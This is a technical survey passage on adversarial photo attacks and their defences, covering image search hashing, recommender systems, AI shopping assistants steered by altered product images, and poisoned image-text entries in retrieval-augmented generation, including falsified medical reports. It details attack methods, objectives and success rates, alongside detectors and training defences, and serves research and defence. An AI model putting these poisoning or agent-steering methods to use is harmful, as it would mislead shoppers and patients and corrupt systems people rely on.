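Adversarial training means training a network on altered images so that they mislead it less. Zhou and colleagues first applied it to photo search, replacing every training image with one altered to move its embedding as far as possible. On the eBay photos at a budget of 0.01, an attack that had raised a product to 0.0% of the way down the ranking now raised it only to 7.5%. But at a budget of 0.06, the attack still raised it to 0.1%, which is about 60th place in a catalogue of 60,000. After the training, a photo of the right product came first in 46.4% of unaltered searches, down from 63.1%.

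Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, found that this method trains slowly because the embeddings move in arbitrary directions. Their replacement takes a query, a matching image and a non-matching one, alters the last two so that their embeddings move together, and trains the network to pull them apart. They tested both defences on bird photos with a budget of 8/255:

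| Defence | Right species first, unaltered photos | Position of a top result after a lowering attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 100.0% |
| Earlier method | 8.5% | 97.9% |
| New method | 27.5% | 37.7% |

The new method is clearly better but still loses half the accuracy, and the attack still pushes a product far down the search results. The team also proposes a robustness score that averages the results of nine attacks, because a defence may stop one attack but not another. Testers should report all nine results, since an average can hide a complete failure against one attack.

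Adversarial training has reduced accuracy less for hash codes. An early method from 2021 penalises the network when an altered image gets a different code from the original. Wang and colleagues tested it with 32-bit codes. On NUS-WIDE, it raised mean average precision under DHTA from 26.0% to 56.5%, but lowered the score for unaltered photos from 76.7% to 65.9%. The benefit was smaller on MS COCO, where the score rose from 19.2% to 31.6% under attack and fell from 57.9% to 50.9% without one.

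Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, object that this early method does not train against the worst case. They first compute a "mainstay code" for each image, which is close to the codes of relevant images and far from the others, much like the pharos code. Training then solves

min over θ of max over x′ of d(m, b(x′))

where m is the mainstay code, b(x′) is the hash code of the altered image and θ stands for the network's parameters. The attack looks for the change within the budget that moves the code furthest from m, and the training step adjusts the network to bring it back. Yuan and colleagues report that this makes hashing networks substantially more resistant to several attacks. Xiao and colleagues are more sceptical of adversarial training for hashing. In their own experiments with a general-purpose version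 of it, hashing lost more accuracy than classification does, so they turned to detection.

### Detecting altered photos

Xiao and colleagues built a detector that rejects a photo if it shows any of three signs of an attack. They set its thresholds using only genuine images, so it needs no examples of altered ones.

The first sign of an attack is a large distance between the photo and its search results. A genuine photo has close neighbours, but an untargeted attack such as HAG moves the photo's hash code into an empty region. With ideal 64-bit codes, the altered code would be about 32 bits from a typical category, and almost always between 20 and 44.

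Targeted attacks leave a different trace. They push the network's outputs almost exactly to +1 or −1, so an unusually small total difference between the outputs and their signs (+1 or −1) is suspicious. A genuine photo might produce outputs of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.8, a total difference of 0.6, while an altered photo might produce 0.99, −1.00 and 0.99, a total difference of 0.02.

The last check blurs the photo slightly and encodes it again, because the outputs of an altered photo tend to change more than those of a genuine one.

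With thresholds that wrongly reject 5% of genuine photos, the detector missed few attacks at a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Untargeted attacks missed | Targeted attacks missed | Targeted attacks missed with blurring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.5% | 0.4% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| MS COCO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |

These attackers did not know about the detector. Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that copies the code of a genuine image, keeps the outputs away from +1 and −1, and makes the blurred photo agree with the original. At its best, this attack cut the detection rate to about 40%, but only about 45% of attempts produced a working image. If the 40% applies to the working images, about 27% of all attempts would succeed undetected. An attacker who can prepare images on a copy of the system can keep trying until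 one gets through.

False alarms are also a problem. A service with a million photo searches a day would reject 50,000 genuine ones, so an operator might prefer to flag suspect photos instead of rejecting them, or to raise the thresholds. The checks may be more practical for catalogue uploads, which are fewer and can wait for human review, but the team tested the checks only on queries.

Detection and adversarial training don't help much if the hashing network itself comes from an attacker. *DarkHash* (2025) describes a way to plant a backdoor that is triggered by a pattern in the query. Unlike earlier backdoor attacks on hashing, it doesn't require access to the network's training data.

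## Product photos in recommender systems and shopping assistants

Shops also rank products for people who haven't searched for anything. A recommender system chooses what to show each customer based on what that customer bought or clicked on before. Some recommenders also use product photos, which sellers usually supply, so an altered photo can push a product into customers' recommendations. Much of the research on these visually-aware recommenders dates from 2020 and 2021. More recent work covers AI assistants that view a shop's page and pick a product themselves.

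### How a photo enters the score

Most of these attacks target a model called Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which *VBPR* (2015) introduced. It learns from behaviour such as purchases. In its basic form, the score of item i for user u is

score(u, i) = α + βᵤ + βᵢ + γᵤ·γᵢ + θᵤ·(E fᵢ)

The first two terms are the same for every item, so they don't affect how a user's list is ordered. The term βᵢ reflects how popular the item is overall. γᵤ and γᵢ are short vectors learned from who bought what, and their product is high when the item suits the user's past behaviour. The last term comes from the photo. A ready-made image network turns the photo into a list of features fᵢ, the matrix E condenses these into a few visual dimensions, and θᵤ records how much the user likes each dimension.

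Training repeatedly takes an item i that the user bought and an item j that the user didn't buy, and reduces

loss = −log σ( score(u, i) − score(u, j) )

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. This pushes bought items above the others. A new item has no purchases from which to learn βᵢ and γᵢ, so its score depends almost entirely on its photo. Researchers call this the cold-start problem, and using photos is a common way to ease it.

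Suppose a user has θᵤ = (1, 2), and a new shoe's photo gives E fᵢ = (0.2, 0.1). The photo term is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The seller alters the pixels so that E fᵢ becomes (0.3, 0.7), and the term rises to 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7.

| Item | Behaviour terms | Photo term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular sandal | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Loafer | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Unpopular boot | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| New shoe, original photo | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
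| New shoe, altered photo | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The new shoe moves from third place to second. The same alteration would add just as much to the boot's score, but the boot would reach only 0.7 and stay below the loafer. This is because the boot's poor sales lower its score, while a new item has no sales record to lower its own.

One altered photo can raise a product's score for many users. The average score over all users depends on the photo only through θ̄·(E fᵢ), where θ̄ is the average of the users' visual preferences, so the attacker needs only one target, as with an adversarial hub. A higher average doesn't guarantee that the product will rank near the top for many users, since some of the gain may go to users who still prefer a dozen other products.

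### Early attacks on recommenders

Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020), in *TAaMR*, altered photos of products from a rarely recommended category so that the image network classified them as a popular one, for example, socks as running shoes. On two fashion datasets, attacks with PGD and the fast gradient sign method changed the recommendation lists, while people still saw the original product in the pictures. The attacker needs access to the image network and has to know which category is popular.

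A photo of socks can cross the line into "running shoe" without resembling the running shoes that sell best, however. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, therefore attacked the ranking itself and defined three attackers with progressively less knowledge:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | How the photo gains |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | The trained recommender, including its user vectors | Pixel changes raise the predicted scores directly |
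| Expert | The image network and one product that sells well | Pixel changes move the photo's features towards those of the popular product |
| Semantic | One product that sells well | The picture's visible content borrows from the popular product |

Liu and Larson call the popular product a hook item. The expert attack is fairly realistic because a seller can find a hook item by watching sales trends or advertising, and many shops use public image networks. The semantic attack needs no machine learning. For example, a seller could photograph the new product next to the hook item.

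The researchers tested three recommenders on two real datasets. An ordinary recommender first chose candidates that suited each user, then the researchers added the new item, and a visually-aware recommender ranked them all. The new item therefore faced strong competition, but it was guaranteed a place among the candidates. This assumption is reasonable because platforms do add new items this way to let them gather purchases. On a platform that doesn't, an attacker would first have to get the item selected. In one example, the insider attack put a new shoe at the top of a user's list. It used a budget of 32, presumably out of 255, which is twice what the hub attacks needed, and the change might well be visible on a plain background.

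Liu and Larson also mention the simple precaution of stopping sellers from changing a photo once the item has started to sell. This protects established items but does nothing about photos that sellers altered before the first upload.

### Attacking through an ordinary account

Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, assumed an attacker who knows the image network but nothing about the rest of the recommender. The attacker creates a user account with suitable tastes and watches how the item does there. By the chain rule, the gradient splits into two parts:

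∂s/∂p = (∂s/∂f) · (∂f/∂p)

Here s is the score, p the pixels and f the image features. The attacker can use the public image network to compute exactly how f changes with p. To estimate how s changes with f, the attacker uploads slightly different versions of the photo, records the changes in f and s, and solves the resulting linear equations.

The simplest version needs one trial photo per feature, or 2,048 for a common image network, but Cohen and colleagues found a way to use fewer. Against VBPR, one estimate of ∂s/∂f should be enough for the whole attack, because the photo term is linear in the features and so the derivative never changes.

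An ordinary account shows a ranked list without scores, so the researchers also designed a version of the attack that uses only the item's position. This version is harder to carry out because positions change in jumps. They report that the attacks worked on two datasets, even when photos improved the recommendations only modestly. They stopped after 20 small steps because further steps added noticeable noise, mostly in the white backgrounds common in product photos.

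The main practical obstacle to the attack is the number of uploads it needs. A shop that limits how often a seller can replace a photo, or that takes a day to update its recommendations, would slow the attack considerably. The attacker could get around a per-listing limit by opening many listings, but that would be easier to notice.

A later attack, IPDGI (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), generates promotional images by guided diffusion, as Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Covers and Titles*. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, and guidance steers those steps towards a chosen goal, here a higher place in the recommendations. The changes can then follow the shapes and textures of a natural picture instead of covering it with speckle. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines visual changes with user interaction data.

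### Adversarial training and image cleaning

The best-known defence is Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), from *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2018). It uses the same scoring formula as VBPR but trains on distorted image features as well as the real ones:

total loss = L(f) + λ · max L(f + Δ), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

L is VBPR's loss, Δ is the most damaging change to the features within the limit ε, and λ is the weight given to the loss on the distorted features. A real attacker changes pixels instead, and a small change in pixels can move the features much further than the limit used in AMR's training.

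AMR failed several early tests. Di Noia and colleagues' attack worked on both AMR and VBPR, and Liu and Larson found that neither AMR nor image compression removed the danger. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) also found that using image networks trained to resist altered pixels didn't protect the recommender.

In *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) clean product photos before the recommender uses them, without changing the recommender itself. One network reconstructs each photo without the suspected alteration, and a second detects altered photos. They trained the two networks together and tested them on two collections of Amazon fashion products. They report that detection was accurate and that recommendations under attack were better than with earlier defences.

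Their attacks were mainly FGSM and PGD, aimed at making recommendations worse in general. A seller who wants to promote one product and knows about the cleaning network could compute gradients through it, so a tester should try that attack before relying on the defence.

### When the platform re-encodes the picture

Wang and colleagues tested a newer kind of recommender, which uses vision-language encoders to rank new short videos by their cover, title and frames. A white-box pixel attack on the cover put the video in the top 500 for 91.5% of targeted users. After simulated platform processing (video compression, resizing, cropping and JPEG compression), that share fell to 0.6%.

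Visible edits survived the processing. The team used a program to search for captions, stickers, colours, crops and hashtags that raised a video's ranking for users with unrelated interests. The program had 200 trials per video and access to sample users' scores, which real creators rarely have. Even random words produced most of the gain, so the recommender seems to rank videos higher for certain visible features, whatever they mean.

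The table compares defences on a recommender built with the SigLIP encoder. NDCG@10 measures ranking quality and rises when suitable videos appear nearer the top. The gains are in percentile points, so a gain of 10 moves a video past a tenth of the catalogue. For the last column, the attacker used keywords and fonts that had not appeared in the defence's training.

| Defence | Ranking quality | Recall at 100, new videos | Gain from edits | Gain from unfamiliar edits |
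|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0475 | 11.3% | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| AMR | 0.0304 | 14.9% | 2.4 | 18.9 |
| Training on realistic edits | 0.0409 | 11.4% | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| Ignoring cover and title | 0.0210 | 17.0% | 0.0 | – |

AMR almost eliminated the gain in the main test, but it reduced ranking quality by 36% and gave no protection against the unfamiliar edits. Training on realistic edits worked better against them. It also reduced a penalty on honest creators. When a creator repeated the video's title on its cover, the video fell by 10.3 percentile points without a defence and by 6.7 after this training.

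Ignoring the cover and title worked best for new videos but badly for established ones. Wang and colleagues therefore rank new videos mainly by their frames, with any text in the frames masked, and keep the existing system for the rest. The cover and title can change a new video's score by at most a fixed amount, which limits the effect of any edit to them, including edits not tested. The method cut the gain by 81% and kept the quality of the combined list within 4% of the original.

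A shop can't copy this directly, because a product photo doesn't come from a longer video that the shop could check. The nearest equivalent would be to rank new products by details the seller can't freely change, or by photos the shop takes itself.

### Assistants that choose from a page

A shopping assistant receives a request such as "add a Bluetooth speaker to the cart", looks at a screenshot of the results, and selects a product. An attacker has to make the assistant choose a particular product from the few on the page.

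In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) let a seller change both the photo and the description of one product among eight. A language model repeatedly rewrites the description without changing its meaning, and the attack checks whether the assistant picks the product. PGD with a budget of 8/255 alters the photo to move its embedding towards a phrase such as "Best speaker" and away from "Skip this". They optimised each photo on an ensemble of CLIP models, using random crops so that the change would work at different image sizes.

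The table shows the percentage of 100 rounds in which the assistant chose the seller's product. A random choice would give 12.5%. The first column shows results for an older attack that fills the description with praise.

| Assistant's model | Praise in the description | Optimised text | Optimised text and photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 28% | 33% | 41% |
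| Pixtral Large | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Most of the effect came from the text. The photo added between 1 and 8 points. With 100 rounds, each of these differences could be chance, though all four go in the same direction. Optimisation mattered more for concealment. A detector told that one of the eight products was manipulated found it 98% of the time when the description was full of praise, and 26% of the time when the seller had optimised both text and photo.

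In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues changed only the photo, altering its pixels to bring it closer to a popular search term such as "marble table". GPT-4.1 chose the altered product 18.8% of the time, up from 11.8%, and Qwen-2.5-VL chose it 25.3% of the time, up from 6.5%. A seller who can edit the description therefore gains little from also altering the photo when the assistant runs on GPT-4.1, but may gain more with other models.

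### Drawing the model's attention

With access to the assistant's model, pixels alone can do much more. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, attacked the weights, known as attention, that a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. They alter a product photo to maximise the average of

log( attention on the product photo / attention on the whole screenshot )

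over the words of a reply that recommends the product. Aiming at a particular reply is awkward when the assistant answers with the coordinates of a click, because these depend on where the product appears. Attention can be drawn to the photo wherever it is. The attacker optimises for every position in the grid at once and keeps replacing the competing products, so that the result doesn't depend on one arrangement.

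Pixel changes within a budget of 8/255 led four open models to choose the altered product from a page of five 83.7% of the time, up from 20.7% with the unaltered photo. Writing "Choose this product" on the photo, which any shopper would notice, raised the rate to only 35.5%. The pixel changes also worked on several models that others had fine-tuned from the attacked ones. The success rate hardly changed on three of these but fell by 37 to 46 percentage points on a fourth.

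The test page left out prices so that every product would be an equally valid choice. On a second site, which imitated Airbnb and showed prices and ratings, the four models chose the altered listing from a page of eight an average of 50.5% of the time, up from 11.2%. The rates ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL. The extra information may have made the attack less effective on some models, but the photo also took up less of the screen.

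Asking the model to reconsider its choice reduced the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL but barely changed it on GLM-4.6V. A filter for harmful actions would not help, since the user asked to buy an ordinary product.

### Defeating a price limit

A clear instruction to buy the cheapest product should be harder to override, because the assistant can read the prices. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested this on 200 simulated pages based on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with one cheap and one expensive product. Their attack, PriceBlind, alters the expensive product's photo by up to 8/255 to make the model more likely to output that product's coordinates and to move the photo's embedding towards the average of 500 cheap products.

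Two assistants built on open models chose the expensive product 82% and 79% of the time, up from 4%. With either aim alone, the first assistant chose it less than 50% of the time. In some successful attacks, the assistant mentioned the high price but described the product as a basic model or good value. In others, it ignored the price or matched the price to the wrong product. These explanations may not reflect how the model made its choice.

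An encoder trained to resist altered pixels lowered the attack's success rate only from 82% to 58%. Checking the price separately before buying lowered it to 12%, though the assistant's accuracy without an attack also fell, from 96% to 88%. An assistant that gets prices from the shop's own data could enforce a price limit in ordinary code, which a photo can't affect. A request like "find a nice lamp" gives the code no limit to enforce, so the check protects only against breaches of stated limits.

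### From the test page to a live shop

None of these experiments took place in a live shop, and the attackers had different advantages. The table covers attacks that changed only the photo.

| Test | Products on the page | What the attacker knows | Chosen before | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 8 | A popular search term | 12% | 19% |
| Seip and Hein, open models | 5 | Model and page layout | 21% | 84% |
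| Seip and Hein, commercial models | 5 | Page layout | 21–24% | 18–25% |
| Qian and Kang, open models | 2 | Model and the product's place on the screen | 4% | 79–82% |
| Qian and Kang, commercial models | 2 | The product's place on the screen | 2% | 35–41% |

Knowing the page layout gives an attacker an important advantage. Seip and Hein's attacker knows the kind of grid but not the product's position or its competitors. Qian and Kang's attacker optimises the photo on the exact screenshot the assistant will see, or on a page template fixed enough to give the product's coordinates. On a real site, the position changes with the search, the screen size and the other products in stock. The difference in layout knowledge may partly explain why PriceBlind worked on commercial models and the attention attack didn't. The papers also tested different models. Qian and Kang used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro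 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, while Seip and Hein used GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are both small.

The two teams also report different results for compression, which most shops apply to uploads. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the attention attack's success rate almost to the rate for unaltered photos on all four open models. Accounting for compression when preparing the photo raised the attack's average success rate back to 41%. PriceBlind still succeeded 72% of the time after harsher compression at quality 50. It may have withstood compression better because it used randomly resized images during optimisation, but neither team tested the other's attack this way.

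A tester should therefore upload the altered photo through the shop's normal process and let the assistant open the resulting page itself, where it will see prices, ratings and real competitors. The test should also include a listing with an unaltered photo and a description full of praise, since such a listing was nearly as effective on GPT-4.1 as the best optimised one.

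## Poisoned image-text entries in retrieval-augmented generation

A shopping assistant works with the products already on the page. A RAG system has to find its evidence first, often among hundreds of thousands of entries, so a planted entry has to be retrieved before it can change the answer. With R for the retriever, G for the generator, D for the knowledge base, q for the question, p for the planted entry and a for the attacker's answer, the conditions are

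p ∈ R(q, D ∪ {p})

G(q, R(q, D ∪ {p})) = a

### How a pair divides the work

In a poisoned entry made of an image and a text, the image can get the entry retrieved while the text changes the answer. *Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who photographs a protected animal and asks whether people may hunt and eat it. The retriever looks for stored images that resemble the photo, so the attacker plants an image with a similar embedding. The generator then reads the accompanying text, which calls the animal a common edible species.

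In the systems Yu and colleagues tested, the attack worked only when an altered image and a false text were in the same entry. False texts without matching images had a success rate of 0% because the retriever compared only images and never returned those texts. Altered images without false texts reached the generator but contained no false claims for it to repeat. The attack also failed when the same images and texts were planted in separate entries.

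Other systems are built differently, and the design determines what an attacker has to falsify.

| The retriever compares the query with | The generator receives | What the attacker has to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Text | The image and the text |
| Stored images | Image and text | The image, and usually the text |
| Stored images and their texts | Image and text | The text can be enough |
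| Stored images, or captions the system writes itself | Image | The image alone |

### Copying or imitating the user's photo

The simplest way to match a photo submitted with a question is to plant a copy of it in the knowledge base. One version of the attack in *Poisoned-MRAG*, later retitled *MRAG-Corrupter*, does this and pairs the copy with false text. If the retriever compares only images, the copy has a cosine similarity of 1 with the user's photo, so no genuine entry can outrank it, however large the knowledge base. If the retriever also uses text, the false text must also be relevant to the question. The attacker needs no access to the encoder, but the picture and text contradict each other, which a knowledgeable reviewer might notice.

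The other version hides the contradiction. The attacker starts with a picture that fits the false text, then uses PGD to move its embedding towards the embedding of the user's photo. This step requires access to the encoder or a good substitute. A reviewer sees a picture that fits the text, but the retriever scores the picture as a close match for the user's photo.

With five planted pairs per query, the attack succeeded for up to 98% of targeted queries in a knowledge base of 481,782 pairs. The team also tested it on a base of 335,135 pairs. The high rate is less surprising because the attacker knows the exact photo the user will submit, and five planted pairs can fill a top-five list, leaving the generator with no genuine evidence. A different photo of the same object would be a harder and more realistic test.

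### One entry for a whole category

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of planted entries to one per targeted query. In another version, one entry covers a whole class of queries, such as photos of one kind of object. The attacker moves the planted image's embedding towards the average embedding of photos in that class. According to Liang and colleagues, the accompanying text gives the generator instructions instead of only stating a false fact.

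The centre is a good target for the same reason the average caption is a good target for a hub. Suppose many photos of one bird species have an average cosine of 0.64 with one another. Their average embedding then has a length of about √0.64 = 0.8, and its average cosine with the photos is also about 0.8. Only an unusually good match, such as a photo of the same bird in the same pose, would outrank an image placed at the centre.

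Yu and colleagues use a similar method. Since the attacker can't predict which photo a user will take, they alter images from other categories to bring their embeddings closer to the typical embedding of photos from the target category. The system they attack also has a reranker, which compares each retrieved text with a blend of the user's photo and question. They therefore have a vision-language model write the false text and repeatedly revise it to pass the reranker and produce the attacker's answer.

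They planted five entries per targeted question in two knowledge bases built from Wikipedia, one with 100,000 entries and one with 2 million. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in both. The result in the larger base fits the reasoning above. An encyclopaedia covers many subjects but has only a few pictures of each, so most of the additional entries concern other subjects and don't compete with the planted ones. However, the attacker knew the parameters of both the retriever and the reranker.

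### Attacks on questions in words

A question without a photo leaves the attacker no image to imitate. Ha and colleagues instead aim the planted image at the embedding of the question's text. Their localised attack plants one entry per question. The attacker chooses a wrong answer, writes a caption that states it, and generates a picture to match. An attacker who knows the retriever then alters the picture to maximise

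L_local = cos(f(x), g(q))

where x is the picture, q is the question, and f and g are the image and text encoders.

On picture questions from MultimodalQA, a set of questions that require evidence from text, tables and pictures, the retriever returned the planted entry for 88.8% of the questions, and the system gave the attacker's answer for 56.8%. If all those answers came from questions that retrieved the entry, the generator followed the entry 64% of the time when it was retrieved. The attack therefore failed more often at generation than at retrieval.

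The globalised attack aims one image at all the questions at once:

L_global = Σᵢ cos(f(x), g(qᵢ))

This turns the picture into an adversarial hub. Its text doesn't have to contain a believable answer to any of the questions, because the attacker only wants to spoil the system's output. If the attacker also knows the reranker and the generator, the loss gains two more terms:

L = λ₁ · L_global + λ₂ · Σᵢ log P(reranker accepts x for qᵢ) + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) · Σᵢ log P(generator refuses to answer qᵢ)

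The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each stage counts. A single planted entry of this kind could reduce the system's accuracy to 0%. An operator would soon notice if every answer were wrong, but could easily miss a false answer to a single question.

### When false text is enough

Ha and colleagues also tried pairing the false text with the original image. The retriever returned this entry for 43.2% of questions, but the system gave the attacker's answer for only 4.8%. The result suggests that an attacker has to falsify the image, though part of it follows from how the test system works.

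The retriever in this test scores only the images, so an entry's text can't affect its rank. A planted entry that reuses the genuine picture gets the same score as the genuine entry, and 43.2% is close to an even split between the two. The test therefore couldn't have shown that false text helps an entry get retrieved.

The generator repeated the false text for at most one in nine of the questions that retrieved the entry (4.8% out of 43.2%), compared with 64% in the full attack. The design doesn't explain why the rate was so low, but the likely reason is that the generator also received the original picture, which contradicted the text, whereas the picture and text agreed in the full attack.

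In MM-MEPA, the attack by Edemacu and Shokri, the retriever scores the text as well as the image, and false text does much better. The attacker leaves the picture alone and looks for a caption t that solves

maximise g(q)·g(t), subject to f(x)·g(t) ≥ τ

The first part brings the caption close to the question. The condition sets a threshold τ for the caption's similarity to its picture, so that the pair passes an automatic check that the two belong together. In practice, GPT-4.1 mini writes several captions, each containing a plausible wrong answer. The attacker discards those too far from the picture and keeps the one closest to the question. For a question about the style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, the planted caption describes them as studs.

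Edemacu and Shokri planted one caption per question. They used 230 questions from MultimodalQA, for which the generator received the top result, and 2,511 from WebQA, a set of questions about web images, for which it received the top two. The attacker knew the questions but not the retriever or the generator. Choosing the caption still requires embeddings, which an attacker could compute with a public encoder. These are the results with LLaVA as the generator:

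| Questions and retriever | Right image retrieved, before | Planted caption retrieved | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Counted as attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 59.1% | 38.7% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.3% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 38.3% | 7.9% | 52.4% |
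| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 39.4% | 6.3% | 54.7% |

The best-known figure from this work, a success rate of over 91%, comes from SigLIP on MultimodalQA with BLIP-2, an older generator. SigLIP rarely retrieved the right image even without an attack, so the planted caption had little competition. With CLIP, the success rate on the same questions was 40% to 50%, depending on the generator.

Even these figures are probably too high, because any answer that appears in the planted caption counts as a success. With CLIP and BLIP-2, the retriever returned the planted caption for 40.4% of the MultimodalQA questions, yet 50.0% of the attacks counted as successful. The generator received only one entry per question, so some answers must have matched the caption by coincidence.

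The loss of correct answers is a better measure. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. LLaVA would presumably have answered about 60% of the affected questions correctly, adding 24 points to its accuracy, so the false caption seems to have eliminated about three-quarters of those correct answers. On WebQA, the retriever still returned the right image for 52.8% of questions after the attack, but LLaVA answered only 7.9% correctly.

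LLaVA often followed false captions that accompanied genuine pictures, while the generator Ha and colleagues tested rarely did. The wording of the captions may explain part of the difference, since Edemacu and Shokri asked for subtle and realistic contradictions. The stricter scoring by Ha and colleagues probably matters too, because a system can stop answering correctly without giving the attacker's chosen answer.

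In their benchmark of poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that an attacker can often keep the image fixed and change only the text. They attribute this to the loose connection between images and texts in multimodal knowledge bases. Changing only the text makes the attack an ordinary text attack, for which many methods already exist.

### Medical records and unknown questions

The attacks described so far target known questions, photos or categories. Yang and colleagues designed M³Att for an attacker who has only a sample of the knowledge base. The attacker sorts the sample into 40 clusters and plants one altered image near the centre of each. To find a centre, the attacker averages the embeddings of the 50 images closest to the middle of the cluster. The attacker then runs ten rounds of PGD on each of several candidate images, and another 500 rounds on the most promising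 one with a budget of 16/255.

This method is harder to use on medical images. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy from nearly the same angle, so many genuine entries lie very close to any new X-ray, and several may be closer to it than an image at the centre of a cluster. In one example from the study, an altered image reached the top five results for 5% of queries, up from 0.01% before the alteration. An attacker therefore needs many such images to cover a whole knowledge base.

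Yang and colleagues argue that a generator with medical knowledge may correct an obvious error, so they have GPT-5 create the false text by rewriting genuine reports in ways a doctor might find plausible. It may change how serious a finding sounds, for example from "acute" to "chronic". It may replace the diagnosis with another that looks similar in the image and is about as common, such as pulmonary oedema instead of viral pneumonia. Or it may change the advice, for example from an immediate scan to a follow-up in six months.

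The table shows GPT-4o's results on two collections of chest X-rays and two of tissue images. Yang and colleagues adjusted the scores so that 0% means no better than guessing and 100% means every answer is correct. The clean scores are averages over retrievers, and the fourth column is for CLIP. The last column covers only the questions for which the retriever returned a planted entry.

| Task | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Poisoned base | Planted entry retrieved |
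|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-XRay, yes or no | 67.4% | 89.6% | 77.9% | 61.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR, multiple choice | 58.0% | 69.6% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| CRC100k, tissue type | 46.7% | 93.3% | 78.4% | 0.0% |
| MHIST, tissue type | 12.1% | 70.2% | 39.6% | 14.3% |

Once retrieved, a poisoned entry left GPT-4o doing no better than random guessing on CRC100k, although the model could classify many of the images correctly without retrieval. On MHIST, the model's score fell to about what it achieves on its own, so the attack mainly removed the benefit of retrieval.

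Retrieval was the weaker part of the attack. The overall score on CRC100k fell by 15 points from 93, and it would have fallen to zero if every question had retrieved a planted entry. This suggests that the retriever returned one for roughly one question in six. The same calculation for MHIST gives a little over half of the questions. Across all tasks and models, performance fell by an average of 8.78%.

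These figures are lower than those for attacks on known questions, but the attacker is much more realistic. The 40 planted entries made up less than 1% of each knowledge base. Retrieval success approached 100% when planted entries made up 8% of the base, though adding that many without attracting attention would be hard. Yang and colleagues report similar retrieval success for an attacker who has no access to gradients and estimates them from many small trial changes. That attacker still has to measure how each change affects the image's embedding, which an ordinary user of a RAG system can't see.

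A small average loss can still be dangerous in medicine. The planted reports affect any patient whose images resemble them, and a plausible wrong diagnosis is harder to catch than a refusal or an absurd answer.

### Changing the fact inside the picture

Some systems pass only the image to the generator and write their own captions for searching. An attacker's text never reaches the model, so the picture has to contain the false information itself. Vis-Poison edits a genuine picture to do this, without gradients or any access to the system. The steps are:

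1. The attacker finds a genuine picture that answers the question and chooses a wrong answer.
2. A vision-language model writes an instruction for the smallest edit that would make the wrong answer correct.
3. An image-editing model makes the change.
4. A vision-language model checks that the edited picture supports the wrong answer. If it doesn't, the process can start again with the model's comments.

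To poison the answer to "How many toes does a rooster have?", an attacker can change the feet in a picture of a rooster and leave the rest alone. A captioning model summarising the picture describes a rooster with little detail about its toes, so the caption stays harmless and still matches the question. When the generator receives the same picture with the question, it bases its answer on the altered feet.

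The models ran on a single consumer graphics card. With one attempt per question, they produced usable pictures for 4,416 of 6,046 questions, or 73%. The success rates below exclude the other questions, which is fair because an attacker can check a picture before uploading it.

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 of these pictures, one per question, in knowledge bases filled with ordinary photos. Retrieval counted as successful only if the poisoned picture ranked first. For a base of photos from MS COCO, the success rates were:

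| How the system searches | 1,000 photos | 10,000 photos | 30,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embeddings | 88.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| SigLIP embeddings | 92.6% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL embeddings | 94.6% | 88.6% | 84.1% |
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% |

With CLIP, retrieval success fell by 14 percentage points when the base grew tenfold, and by another 8 when it then tripled. If the decline continued at that rate, success would be around 50% in a base of about 480,000 entries, the size of the larger base in *Poisoned-MRAG*. The decline was slower with the stronger encoder and the better captions, because a system that is better at finding relevant pictures is also better at finding an edited one.

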